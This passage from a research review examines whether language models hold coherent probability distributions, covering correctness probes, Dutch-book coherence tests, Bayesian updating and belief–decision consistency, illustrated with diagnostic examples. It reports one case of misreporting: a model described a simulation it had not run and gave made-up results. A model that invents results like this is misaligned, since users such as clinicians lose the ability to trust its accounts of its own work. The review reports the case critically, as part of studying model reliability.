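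The conflict with the forecasting results is smaller than it looks. A forecast depends on articles that stay in the prompt, so a model that recomputes it at each step will tend to reach the same answer. But a secret number appears nowhere in the text, so unless the model keeps it in its activations, it has to pick again each time. The drift disappears when researchers write the choice into the prompt. For the same reason, a model that plays a patient for medical students might switch diseases halfway through the interview.

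The drift is evidence against a stable hidden choice, but not against a distribution. Suppose a model assigns about 10% probability to each of ten numbers and rules some out as it answers questions. Its top candidate may change often, even if its probabilities change only as much as its answers require. Luo and colleagues did not compare the drift with that of such a model.

### What a correctness probe detects

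A probe can predict whether an answer is right without having found a representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found that their truth probes for LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model, failed on negated sentences, and that adding negated sentences from another subject to the training data helped little. They point out that researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they know, and that for these statements, being true nearly coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or appearing in textbooks.

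Their objection to reading a probe's output as a degree of belief is more basic. During the probe's training, the probe is penalized for bad probabilities, but the language model is not. A calibrated probe may therefore have turned the model's information into good probabilities that the model itself never computed. This objection applies directly to the forecasting probes.

Herrmann and Levinstein also tested a method that needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Since 50% for everything would satisfy this, the method also rewards extreme values, so 99% and 1% always score better than 60% and 40%. The probe's numbers therefore can't be degrees of belief. On LLaMA 30B, the probes met the method's conditions well but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly, where 50% is the worst possible score. Numbers that are coherent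 under negation are thus easy to extract from activations, but they may have nothing to do with truth.

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that correctness probes mainly read the answer distribution, meaning the probability the model assigns to each answer. They trained probes on accurately labelled pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. In one training set the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers, and in the other to the wrong ones. They then tested all the probes on the same new questions, against a baseline that picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on the first set beat the baseline and probes trained on the second fell below it. If the probes had found a representation of truth, training on either set should have produced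 probes that worked on the new questions.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which one the model preferred. On science exam questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, against 50% for the baseline. This shows that a probe can predict correctness without relying on a representation of truth, because models tend to prefer correct answers, though it doesn't prove that the models lack such a representation. A probe of this kind would fail when the model strongly prefers the wrong diagnosis, which is the case that worries a doctor most.

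Yu and colleagues got a similar result with steering. They built a direction from the differences between correct and wrong answers in Gemma-3-4B and pushed the activations along it. This favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether it was correct or wrong.

Preferences of this kind can be readable well before the answer appears. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write a few lines before giving a verdict on simple arithmetic questions, such as whether a sum is even. At each token, they compared the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. The preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, and matched it even when the verdict was wrong. Linear probes recovered the strength of the preference with correlations of about 0.95, but did worse on differently worded prompts, so they do not meet Herrmann and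 Levinstein's uniformity requirement for belief. Steering shifted the preference without reliably changing the verdict.

### One number or a whole distribution

The forecasting probes produce a single number, the probability that the model's answer is right. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish this confidence from uncertainty, which they define as how spread out the model's predictions are. Activations can add information about both. In one of their examples, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all give the same wrong result, so semantic entropy would miss the error, but the model's activations resemble those of an uncertain model.

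Confidence and spread together don't determine a distribution. Suppose a doctor gives one patient a 50% probability of pneumonia, 45% of an embolism and 5% of heart failure, and gives another patient 50%, 5% and 45%. Confidence in pneumonia is 50% for both patients, and the spread, measured as entropy, is 0.86 nats for both, but an embolism is nine times more likely for the first patient. A probe that reads only confidence and spread can't tell these patients apart.

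Yu and colleagues' probes come closer, since they score every candidate answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, they ranked about 80% of answer pairs in the same order as the model's own probabilities. This ranking indicates which answers the model is more likely to give, but not how likely each one is or what the patient's risk is.

A probe for the full distribution would need one output per disease and targets to fit those outputs to. Shai and Balcells and their colleagues could use the exact probabilities of an ideal observer, but nobody has these for real patients. The probe could be trained on confirmed diagnoses instead, but then it may learn its own diagnostic rule. Fitting the probe on invented cases might avoid both problems. Each prompt would state how common each disease is and how often it causes each finding, so the correct probabilities could be calculated with Bayes'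 theorem. If the same probe then gave sensible probabilities for ordinary patients' notes, it would be hard to attribute them to a rule learned from those notes. Researchers could next raise the encoded probability of an embolism and check whether the model lowers its probability for pneumonia and becomes more likely to mention heparin.

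## Whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability and Bayes' theorem

Few doctors can probe a model's activations, but anyone can ask it several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. These checks can show that the model's probabilities break the rules of probability, and they can test whether it revises them as Bayes' theorem requires.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

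Goldstein's argument used a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give a minimal example in which an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If it uses those probabilities as prices for tickets that pay 1 when their outcome happens, it pays 1.1 for both tickets and gets back 1, losing 0.1. If the prices added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from it and collect 1, so it would again lose 0.1.

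More generally, suppose the agent gives event $H_j$ a probability of $q_j$ and holds $s_j$ tickets on it, with a negative number for tickets it has sold. If the outcome is $\theta$, its gain is

$$\Pi(\theta)=\sum_j s_j\,\bigl(1_{\{\theta\in H_j\}}-q_j\bigr)$$

where the indicator is 1 if $H_j$ happened and 0 if not. A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes the gain negative for every outcome. This is possible exactly when the probabilities break one of the axioms of probability, so looking for a Dutch book is a test of coherence.

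Filbry and colleagues look for violations of three rules. Normalization requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Monotonicity requires a broad event to be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes. Suppose a model gives 20% to an embolism but 25% to an embolism in both lungs. A bookmaker could sell the model a ticket that pays $100 on the narrower event for $25, and buy from it a ticket that pays $100 on the broader event for $20. The model would lose at least $5, because whenever the ticket it bought pays out, so does the one it sold.

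Extensionality requires two descriptions of the same event to have the same probability. Suppose a model gives "a pulmonary embolism" 20% and "a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs" 30%. Someone who used these probabilities to price tickets that pay $100 would buy a ticket on the blood clot from a bookmaker for $30 and sell the bookmaker one on the pulmonary embolism for $20. Both tickets pay out in the same cases, so the payouts cancel and the bettor loses $10 whatever the diagnosis.

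### Early findings of incoherence

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models of the time for the probabilities of related events. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, such as $P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$. The sums often differed from zero, in the same directions as people's do. When they repeated a question, the models' answers varied most for middling probabilities, as people's do.

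They connect this to the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement in which a person calls a few cases to mind, counts how many fit, and then moves the estimate towards 50% because a few cases are weak evidence. Suppose every probability moves a fifth of the way to 50%. The breathless patient's probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% then become 50%, 26% and 34%, which add up to 110%. The probabilities of an embolism and no embolism become 26% and 74%, which still add up to 100%, so the simplest test of coherence would miss the problem.

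Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, found a gap between the answers a model chooses and the text it writes. They told Llama 3.3 70B that 18% of hospital workers were in surgical wards, where 8% had burnout and 13% had anxiety. Among the other workers, 16% had burnout and 10% had anxiety. When a multiple-choice question asked how likely a worker named Sam was to have anxiety, the model gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. But when it completed an open-text reply about Sam's condition, it named anxiety as the most prevalent, even though the averages it then worked out were higher for burnout (14.6%) than for anxiety (10.5%).

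A difference between these two measurements isn't always a fault, as the example of the doctor who always names pneumonia showed. Naming the less likely condition is harder to justify, and the model did so because it wrote its answer before the calculation. A reasoning model would usually calculate first.

More recent work shows how much the result depends on the method used to extract the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, on 160 items, 60 of them from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. For every label, they asked the model whether the label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The token probabilities of "yes" to the two questions added up to 74% on average, while the probabilities the model stated in words added up to 105%. The model rejected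 both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when judged by its token probabilities, and accepted both in 47 when judged by its stated probabilities. The same model therefore erred in opposite directions depending on the method, which supports Keeling and Street's doubt that either method measures a credence.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text and that its developer trained for calibrated decisions. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a question and its negation differed from 100% by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 29 for Qwen's token probabilities and 12 for Qwen's stated probabilities. But when they asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities added up to 114%. A bias towards 50% would explain this excess and why Jev gave too little probability to "either of the other two labels", but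 not why its answers to questions containing "not" were about right on average.

### One conversation or many

Filbry and colleagues ran their three tests on 30 scenarios, ten for each test, based on ForecastBench questions about future events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a new conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book in almost every combination of model and test.

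Some of the contradictions were large. Gemini gave a 35% chance to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance to neither happening, a total of 123%. It gave a 60% chance to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October, but an 80% chance to Russia controlling at least 75% of it. It gave a 3% chance to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question was worded as a four-figure death toll.

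Filbry and colleagues then asked the related questions one after another in the same conversation. The share of scenarios with a Dutch book fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma. It also fell markedly for Qwen. They infer that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no persistent representation shared across conversations.

The first part of this reading is well supported, since a model that could not apply the rules would also fail within one conversation. The second part is less certain, because earlier answers stay in the text of a single conversation. A model that has just written 35% for a blockade can subtract it from 100% when the next question asks about no blockade, even if it would have written 20% for a blockade on another run. The secret number in the game of 20 questions similarly stopped drifting once researchers wrote it into the prompt. Success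 within a conversation therefore shows that the model can keep its numbers consistent, but not that the first number expressed a settled estimate.

Incoherent answers across conversations also don't prove that a model lacks a common representation. Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted any deviation as a violation, reasoning that a bookmaker can exploit even a small one by raising the stakes. Suppose a model's answers centre on 20% for an embolism and 80% for none, but each varies by a few points from run to run. The two would rarely add up to exactly 100%, even though their averages are coherent. Random variation is a less likely explanation for a total of 123%. At least one pair was also not quite equivalent, because a court can temporarily block a rule without striking it down.

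A better way to test for a common representation would be to ask the model each question many times, in several wordings, and compare the average answers. If the averages were coherent, the model would have a stable estimate, and its single answers would be that estimate plus some noise. Otherwise, the wording would be changing the estimate itself.

### Noise and lasting inconsistency

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates these two possibilities for seven current models. He tests the law of total probability:

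$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Suppose a model gives the breathless patient a 40% chance of a clot in a leg vein. It puts the probability of an embolism at 45% if there is a clot and at 5% if there isn't. These figures imply a 21% chance of an embolism (0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.05). If the model answers 35% when asked directly, its answer depends on whether the doctor breaks the question into parts.

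Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call. The model had to infer the hidden variable from records in the prompt, for example whether a source was careful, given its track record, or which of three faults a machine had, given an inspection log. He put some of the items in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap between the direct and the implied answer persisted across them. The results are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 50%:

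| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Noise from rewording | Average error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
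| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because its formula squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. The persistent part is distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

For the two best models, the direct and implied answers differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, although no call included the answers from the others. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scatter around a coherent value, so averaging several would reduce the gap. Gemini's contradictions remain when the question is rephrased.

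Potash's results weigh against those of Filbry and colleagues, but the two studies differ in more than the age of their models. Potash's prompts contain the evidence, and some items state every probability, so separate calls can agree because each works out the answer from the same records. A bare question about Taiwan comes with no such records. A doctor who pastes the same notes into every conversation is closer to Potash's setup, though notes rarely state how often each disease causes each finding. The standard used by Filbry and colleagues is also strict enough that even a gap of half a percentage point would count as a violation. In Potash's study, most models' gaps grew when the records used phrases such as "usually" instead of numbers and the question combined several claims. On these items, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

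The last column of the table shows that a model can be coherent and still inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error is about four times its average gap. Within every model, though, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. A doctor could still use a large gap as a warning sign without knowing the patient's outcome.

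### How models update on evidence

A coherent forecaster must also revise probabilities correctly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in base models. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and some evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem requires the log-odds to change by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

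They read all of these from token probabilities. In one item, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The left side measures how far the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" shifts the model's probabilities towards Austen. The right side measures how much more probability the model assigns to that sentence when the speaker has already named Austen than when the speaker has named Shakespeare.

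The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides across 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and context. It rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and larger models nearly always scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

The updates were too small, which is possible even when the correlation is high. In the smallest and largest models of each family, the observed change was on average between 30% and 48% of the required one. After a positive test, a model updating at the 48% rate would multiply the breathless patient's odds of an embolism by about 2.1 instead of 4.5, and arrive at a probability of 34% instead of 53%. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in stated probabilities, where two models gave posteriors below what their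 own priors and likelihoods implied.

Imran and colleagues do not identify the cause. Measurement error may contribute, because random error in the required update flattens the estimated slope even for a model that updates perfectly. They also caution that token probabilities may be a poor proxy for the beliefs that guide a model's actions, and they tested no post-trained models.

### What reasoning and code change

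Filbry and colleagues used two games to test how post-trained models update on new evidence. In one, a version of 20 questions, the model tried to identify an animal and, after each answer, rated how well every candidate fit all the questions and answers so far. The researchers compared these ratings with the result of multiplying the model's own probabilities for each individual answer. For a patient, this would mean comparing a model's overall probability of embolism with the one implied by its own figures for how often embolism causes each symptom.

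The other game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. The prompt describes eight invented classes of protein, states the prior probability of each, and explains how measurements depend on the class. The model receives the results of up to six experiments and must give the probability of each class. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior.

Without reasoning, all five models tested updated badly in both games. By the end, they put on average over 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The stronger models often ranked the classes correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. In a small example with four equally likely classes, one measurement was −1.47. The density of that value was 0.354 for the first class, 0.012 for the third, and practically zero for the others.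 The posterior for the first class is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 97%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it 64%.

With reasoning turned on, Gemma wrote out the densities, normalized them and got 97%. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior after any number of experiments. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the length limit. The models also kept rechecking correct results for thousands of tokens. In the animal game, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

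The hard version has no formula for the posterior, so one has to approximate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this and named the right method. Without a way to run code, it then described a simulation that it had not carried out and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it simplified so heavily that it ruled out two classes that were still possible. Once it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation. These are its probabilities for a small example with four classes:

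| Protein class | Bayesian reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

The zeros are especially dangerous because updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. If a model gave embolism 0% after the first symptom, it would have to keep it at 0% whatever later scans showed.

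Earlier researchers worked around models' poor updating by fine-tuning them on Bayesian examples or by keeping the distribution in a separate program. One such program, BED-LLM, queries the model about only one animal and one question at a time and carries out the other steps itself. Filbry and colleagues found that current reasoning models identified the animals about as well when they carried out the whole procedure themselves.

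These are strong results about calculation, but the ProteinWorld prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods. A model working from a patient's notes has to estimate them, and the errors that matter for a diagnosis may lie in those estimates.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take evidence into account and measured how far each departs from a Bayesian update. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

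A model that habitually updates too little might land closer to the right answer than one that applies Bayes' theorem exactly to a false assumption. In a hypothetical case, breathlessness and rapid breathing each triple the odds of some disease. If a model treats the two symptoms as independent, exact calculation multiplies the odds by nine and raises a probability of 20% to 69%. But the symptoms usually occur together, so having both only quadruples the odds, and the correct probability is 50%.

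### Today's probability and tomorrow's

Bayes' theorem also requires that a probability, before evidence arrives, equal the expected value of the probability afterward. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Before the test, the breathless patient's probability of embolism is 20%. A positive result, which has a 34% chance, would raise that probability to 53%, and a negative result, which has a 66% chance, would lower it to 3%. The average, 0.34 × 0.53 + 0.66 × 0.03, is again 20%. A doctor who expects the test to raise the probability on average should raise it before testing.

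For the token probabilities of any one future event, the chain rule guarantees the property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a version that can fail. In a randomized trial, the order of the patients carries no information. After seeing $n$ patients, a model should therefore give the same probability $P$ to an outcome $z$ in the next patient as in any later one:

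$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

Measuring the right-hand side means having the model generate the patients in between and averaging its predictions over many runs. If the prediction drifts, the model is treating its own generated data as evidence.

Falck and colleagues tried this with Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed the test on the next 25 flips, but violations became more frequent over the next 100. In an invented diagnostic task, the prompt listed 80 patients with their symptom and disease status, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from a Bayesian reference over the next 40 patients. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian, contrary to Xie and colleagues' account.

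That conclusion is fair for exact Bayesian learning in models of that generation. But exactness is a demanding standard, as Falck and colleagues recognize. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each step has a 63% chance of at least one error in a hundred steps.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) brought the test closer to ordinary use in *From Drift to Coherence*. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one response. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning the models to match their own later predictions also reduced it.

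Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it can't access at first, but the accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy was only 50% under the distribution it reached through repeated answering, compared with 78% for a direct question. With five sampled answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78% and the drift shrank, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Calibration improved on other sets of questions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a martingale need not be well calibrated.

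A model could also pass the test by copying its earlier answers. Suppose it picks one at random and repeats it. After "A, A, C", it gives A a probability of two thirds. If A comes next, this rises to three quarters, and if C comes next, it falls to one half. The expected new probability is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is still two thirds. The probabilities therefore form a martingale whatever the question is, so levelling off is weak evidence of a belief about the answer.

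### Distance from coherence

Exact tests of coherence treat a gap of 1 percentage point the same as a gap of 50. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead measure how far probabilities are from coherence. They trained probes on the activations of 12 open models, nearly all from 2024, to classify statements as true, false or neither. One of their three subjects was medical indications, with statements such as "Pentobarbital is indicated for the treatment of insomnia." They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P".

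The probabilities for x, P and the conditional "Given x, P" are coherent if a single joint distribution could produce all of them. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, the conditional is neither true nor false when x is false, so a coherent model can't give it a higher probability of being true than it gives P. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all such conditions exactly. But the typical change needed to make a pair coherent was small, at 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical indications and 6.2 for the definitions of words.

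Five points would rarely matter to a doctor, except near a threshold, as with the breathless patient's negative test. The distance from coherence also depends on the probe, and was larger with a simpler kind. Since Dies and colleagues trained and calibrated their probes on labelled statements, some of the near-coherence may come from the probes, as Herrmann and Levinstein's objection implies. Dies and colleagues describe the numbers as estimates of how strongly the activations support a statement, not as direct observations of a unique distribution inside the model.

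They use these numbers to measure a belief's stability, which is the share of the model's other accepted or undecided statements that can be added as a condition with the model still holding the belief. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities and 0.71 for medical indications. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more when a simulated user disagreed, though most of the individual differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

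### Bayes' theorem worked out in text

Reasoning models come closest to following Bayes' theorem when they write out the calculation. Given a pre-test probability of 20% and a positive result from a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, such a model can write 0.18/0.34 and arrive at 53%. Whether it then holds a probability distribution depends partly on whether the text it writes counts as part of the system.

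There is a good case that numbers in a chain of thought can amount to an explicit distribution in the strong sense, because they give each diagnosis a weight and the model takes them as input when it generates later tokens. A doctor who works out a probability of 53% on paper and orders a scan because of it is acting on that probability, and it seems arbitrary to require a model to do the calculation in its activations.

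But a distribution of this kind lasts only as long as the conversation, and it is no better than its inputs. If the model had to supply the pre-test probability and wrote 20% in one conversation and 35% in another, Bayes' theorem would turn these into 53% and 71%. Both calculations would be correct, but the model would still have no stable estimate of the probability that the patient has the disease. Written reasoning can also misdescribe what the model did, as when Gemini reported the results of a simulation it never ran.

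*BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how flattery and deference distort a model's updates, defines beliefs as the probabilities a model gives when asked, without assuming that they correspond to anything inside it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests clinical estimates with the law of iterated expectation, and points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. On that view, coherence isn't necessary for belief, and the self-copying model shows that passing a coherence test isn't sufficient either.

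Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use suggests a more direct test. Researchers could let a model calculate the 53%, change the number in its reasoning to 2%, and have it continue. If the model now advises against a scan, it was using the written probability. If it still recommends the scan and gives the same reasons, the calculation had little effect on the decision.

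## Whether stated probabilities explain a model's decisions

If a doctor puts the chance of an embolism at 53% but sends the patient home without a scan, the doctor either doesn't believe the figure or cares very little about missing a clot. The same inference applies to a language model. Researchers can test whether a model's stated probability is consistent with its decision by asking for the probability in one conversation and a decision about the same patient in another.

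In the simplest theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

$$a(x)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid x)\,u(a,\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's notes, $\theta$ is what the patient actually has, $P$ is the agent's belief, and $u$ is the utility of each action given $\theta$. An observer sees neither $P$ nor $u$, so a surprising choice could come from either. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues derive two conditions that a stated probability must meet whatever the utilities are, as long as they depend only on the action and $\theta$.

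### Two conditions on a stated probability

If the stated probability $p$ is the agent's belief, it must contain everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its choice. Once we know $p$, the action $a$ should give no further information about $\theta$:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

Suppose a model gives each of 100 breathless patients a 35% probability of having an embolism and recommends a scan for 50 of them. Of those 50, 25 have an embolism, and of the other 50, 10 do. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, since 35 of the 100 patients have an embolism. But embolisms were more common among the patients recommended for a scan, so the model used information in its recommendations that it left out of its stated probabilities.

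A model that states random numbers and acts at random would also meet this condition, so the probability must guide actions as well. Let $q_a(p)$ be the share of cases with stated probability $p$ in which the model takes action $a$. Let $d_a$ be how much more that action is worth when the patient has the disease than when the patient doesn't. Then for any two stated probabilities $p<p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\;\le\;\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

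As the stated probability rises, choices must shift towards actions that are worth more if the disease is present. The test can be run without knowing the values $d_a$, because a model passes if any set of values, not all equal, satisfies the inequality. If the only actions are to scan or not to scan, the share of scans must always move in the same direction as the stated probability rises. A model that recommends a scan for 20% of patients at a stated probability of 10%, for 70% at 35%, and for 40% at 60% fails, whatever its preferences.

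An agent can meet both conditions without being perfectly rational. They hold for an agent that only tends to pick the better action, and for one that trades usefulness against a penalty for departing from its default behaviour, as many post-trained models do. Yamin and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent that believes the stated probabilities would produce the same pattern of choices.

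### Four diagnostic tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Cases of structural heart disease came from hospital records, cases of diabetes from a US health survey, and cases of fever and infant colic from two probability models that a paediatric specialist had built. For each task, they used 200 cases and repeated their questions five times. They asked for the probability in one conversation and, in another, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

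All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure by how much, the researchers trained one classifier to predict the true condition from the stated probability alone and another that also used the action. The table gives the reduction in squared error from adding the action:

| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
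| Heart disease | 9.9% | 18.4% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant colic | 6.9% | 6.3% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | 1.9% | −0.1% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 4.9% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek are small, and Yamin and colleagues write that the strongest models come close to acting on their stated beliefs. This is truer of diabetes and fever than of heart disease, where the action improved the prediction by 10% to 22%.

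Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix the failure, and the example of the 100 patients shows why. Recalibration can replace 35% with another number, but all 100 patients would get the same new number, so it still can't distinguish the patients the model would scan from those it wouldn't.

The results were better for the second condition. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Six were inconclusive, including all four for diabetes, and one, Llama on fever, violated the condition.

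A belief should also stay the same when only the reward for reporting it changes. When the researchers told the models they would be scored by squared error, GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the question was repeated. Llama's changed by 22 percentage points, about twice its normal variation.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the stated probabilities were coherent, using much the same rule as Potash. The models usually broke the rule by much more than a classifier trained on the true probabilities did, and models that did well on the tests of choice did not reliably do well on this one. A model's decisions can therefore follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities contradict one another.

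### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether one hidden number per case can predict everything a model says and does about that case, instead of treating any single answer as the model's belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

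Each case came with 16 prompts in separate conversations. Three asked for a probability, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. If $z$ is the hidden degree of belief, the probability of a "yes" to decision $j$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

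where the logit is the log-odds. With $\alpha_j=1.4$ and $\beta_j=2$, a model is equally likely to recommend or reject a scan when its belief is about 33%. It recommends one about 20% of the time at a belief of 20%, and 80% of the time at 50%. The formula is deliberately rigid, because a flexible enough one could encode any behaviour in a single number.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden number, $z$, from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, so 0.9 means the prediction ranks two cases with different answers correctly 90% of the time. The predictions stayed accurate for subjects and kinds of decisions that the researchers had left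 out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

A doctor using one of the best models wouldn't need all 16 prompts, because one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that all the other answers gave together. For weak models, it gave much less.

The design of the prompts explains part of this success. Twelve of the 13 decision prompts specified a probability threshold, costs or payoffs, and all of them let the model reason first. A capable model can therefore estimate the probability again each time and compare it with the threshold. Those estimates still have to agree across conversations, which is easier when every prompt contains the same evidence, as in Potash's study.

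### The same choice in different words

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. For the breathless patient, the prompt could tell the model to scan if the probability of an embolism is at least 20%. It could instead state that missing an embolism is four times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Or it could offer a bet that gains four points if the patient has an embolism and loses one otherwise. All three have a threshold of 20%, so a model that gives an embolism a 25% probability should choose the scan or take the bet each time.

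The strongest models came close to the instructed thresholds and varied little between wordings. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend a test, which could reflect caution about betting rather than a changed belief. Their choices still rose and fell with the same hidden number. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief without converting them consistently into probabilities. The 35% that the model stated for the breathless patient and the 55% that its choices implied could likewise express one degree of belief on two different scales. Showing this would require evidence that the two numbers rise and fall together across many patients.

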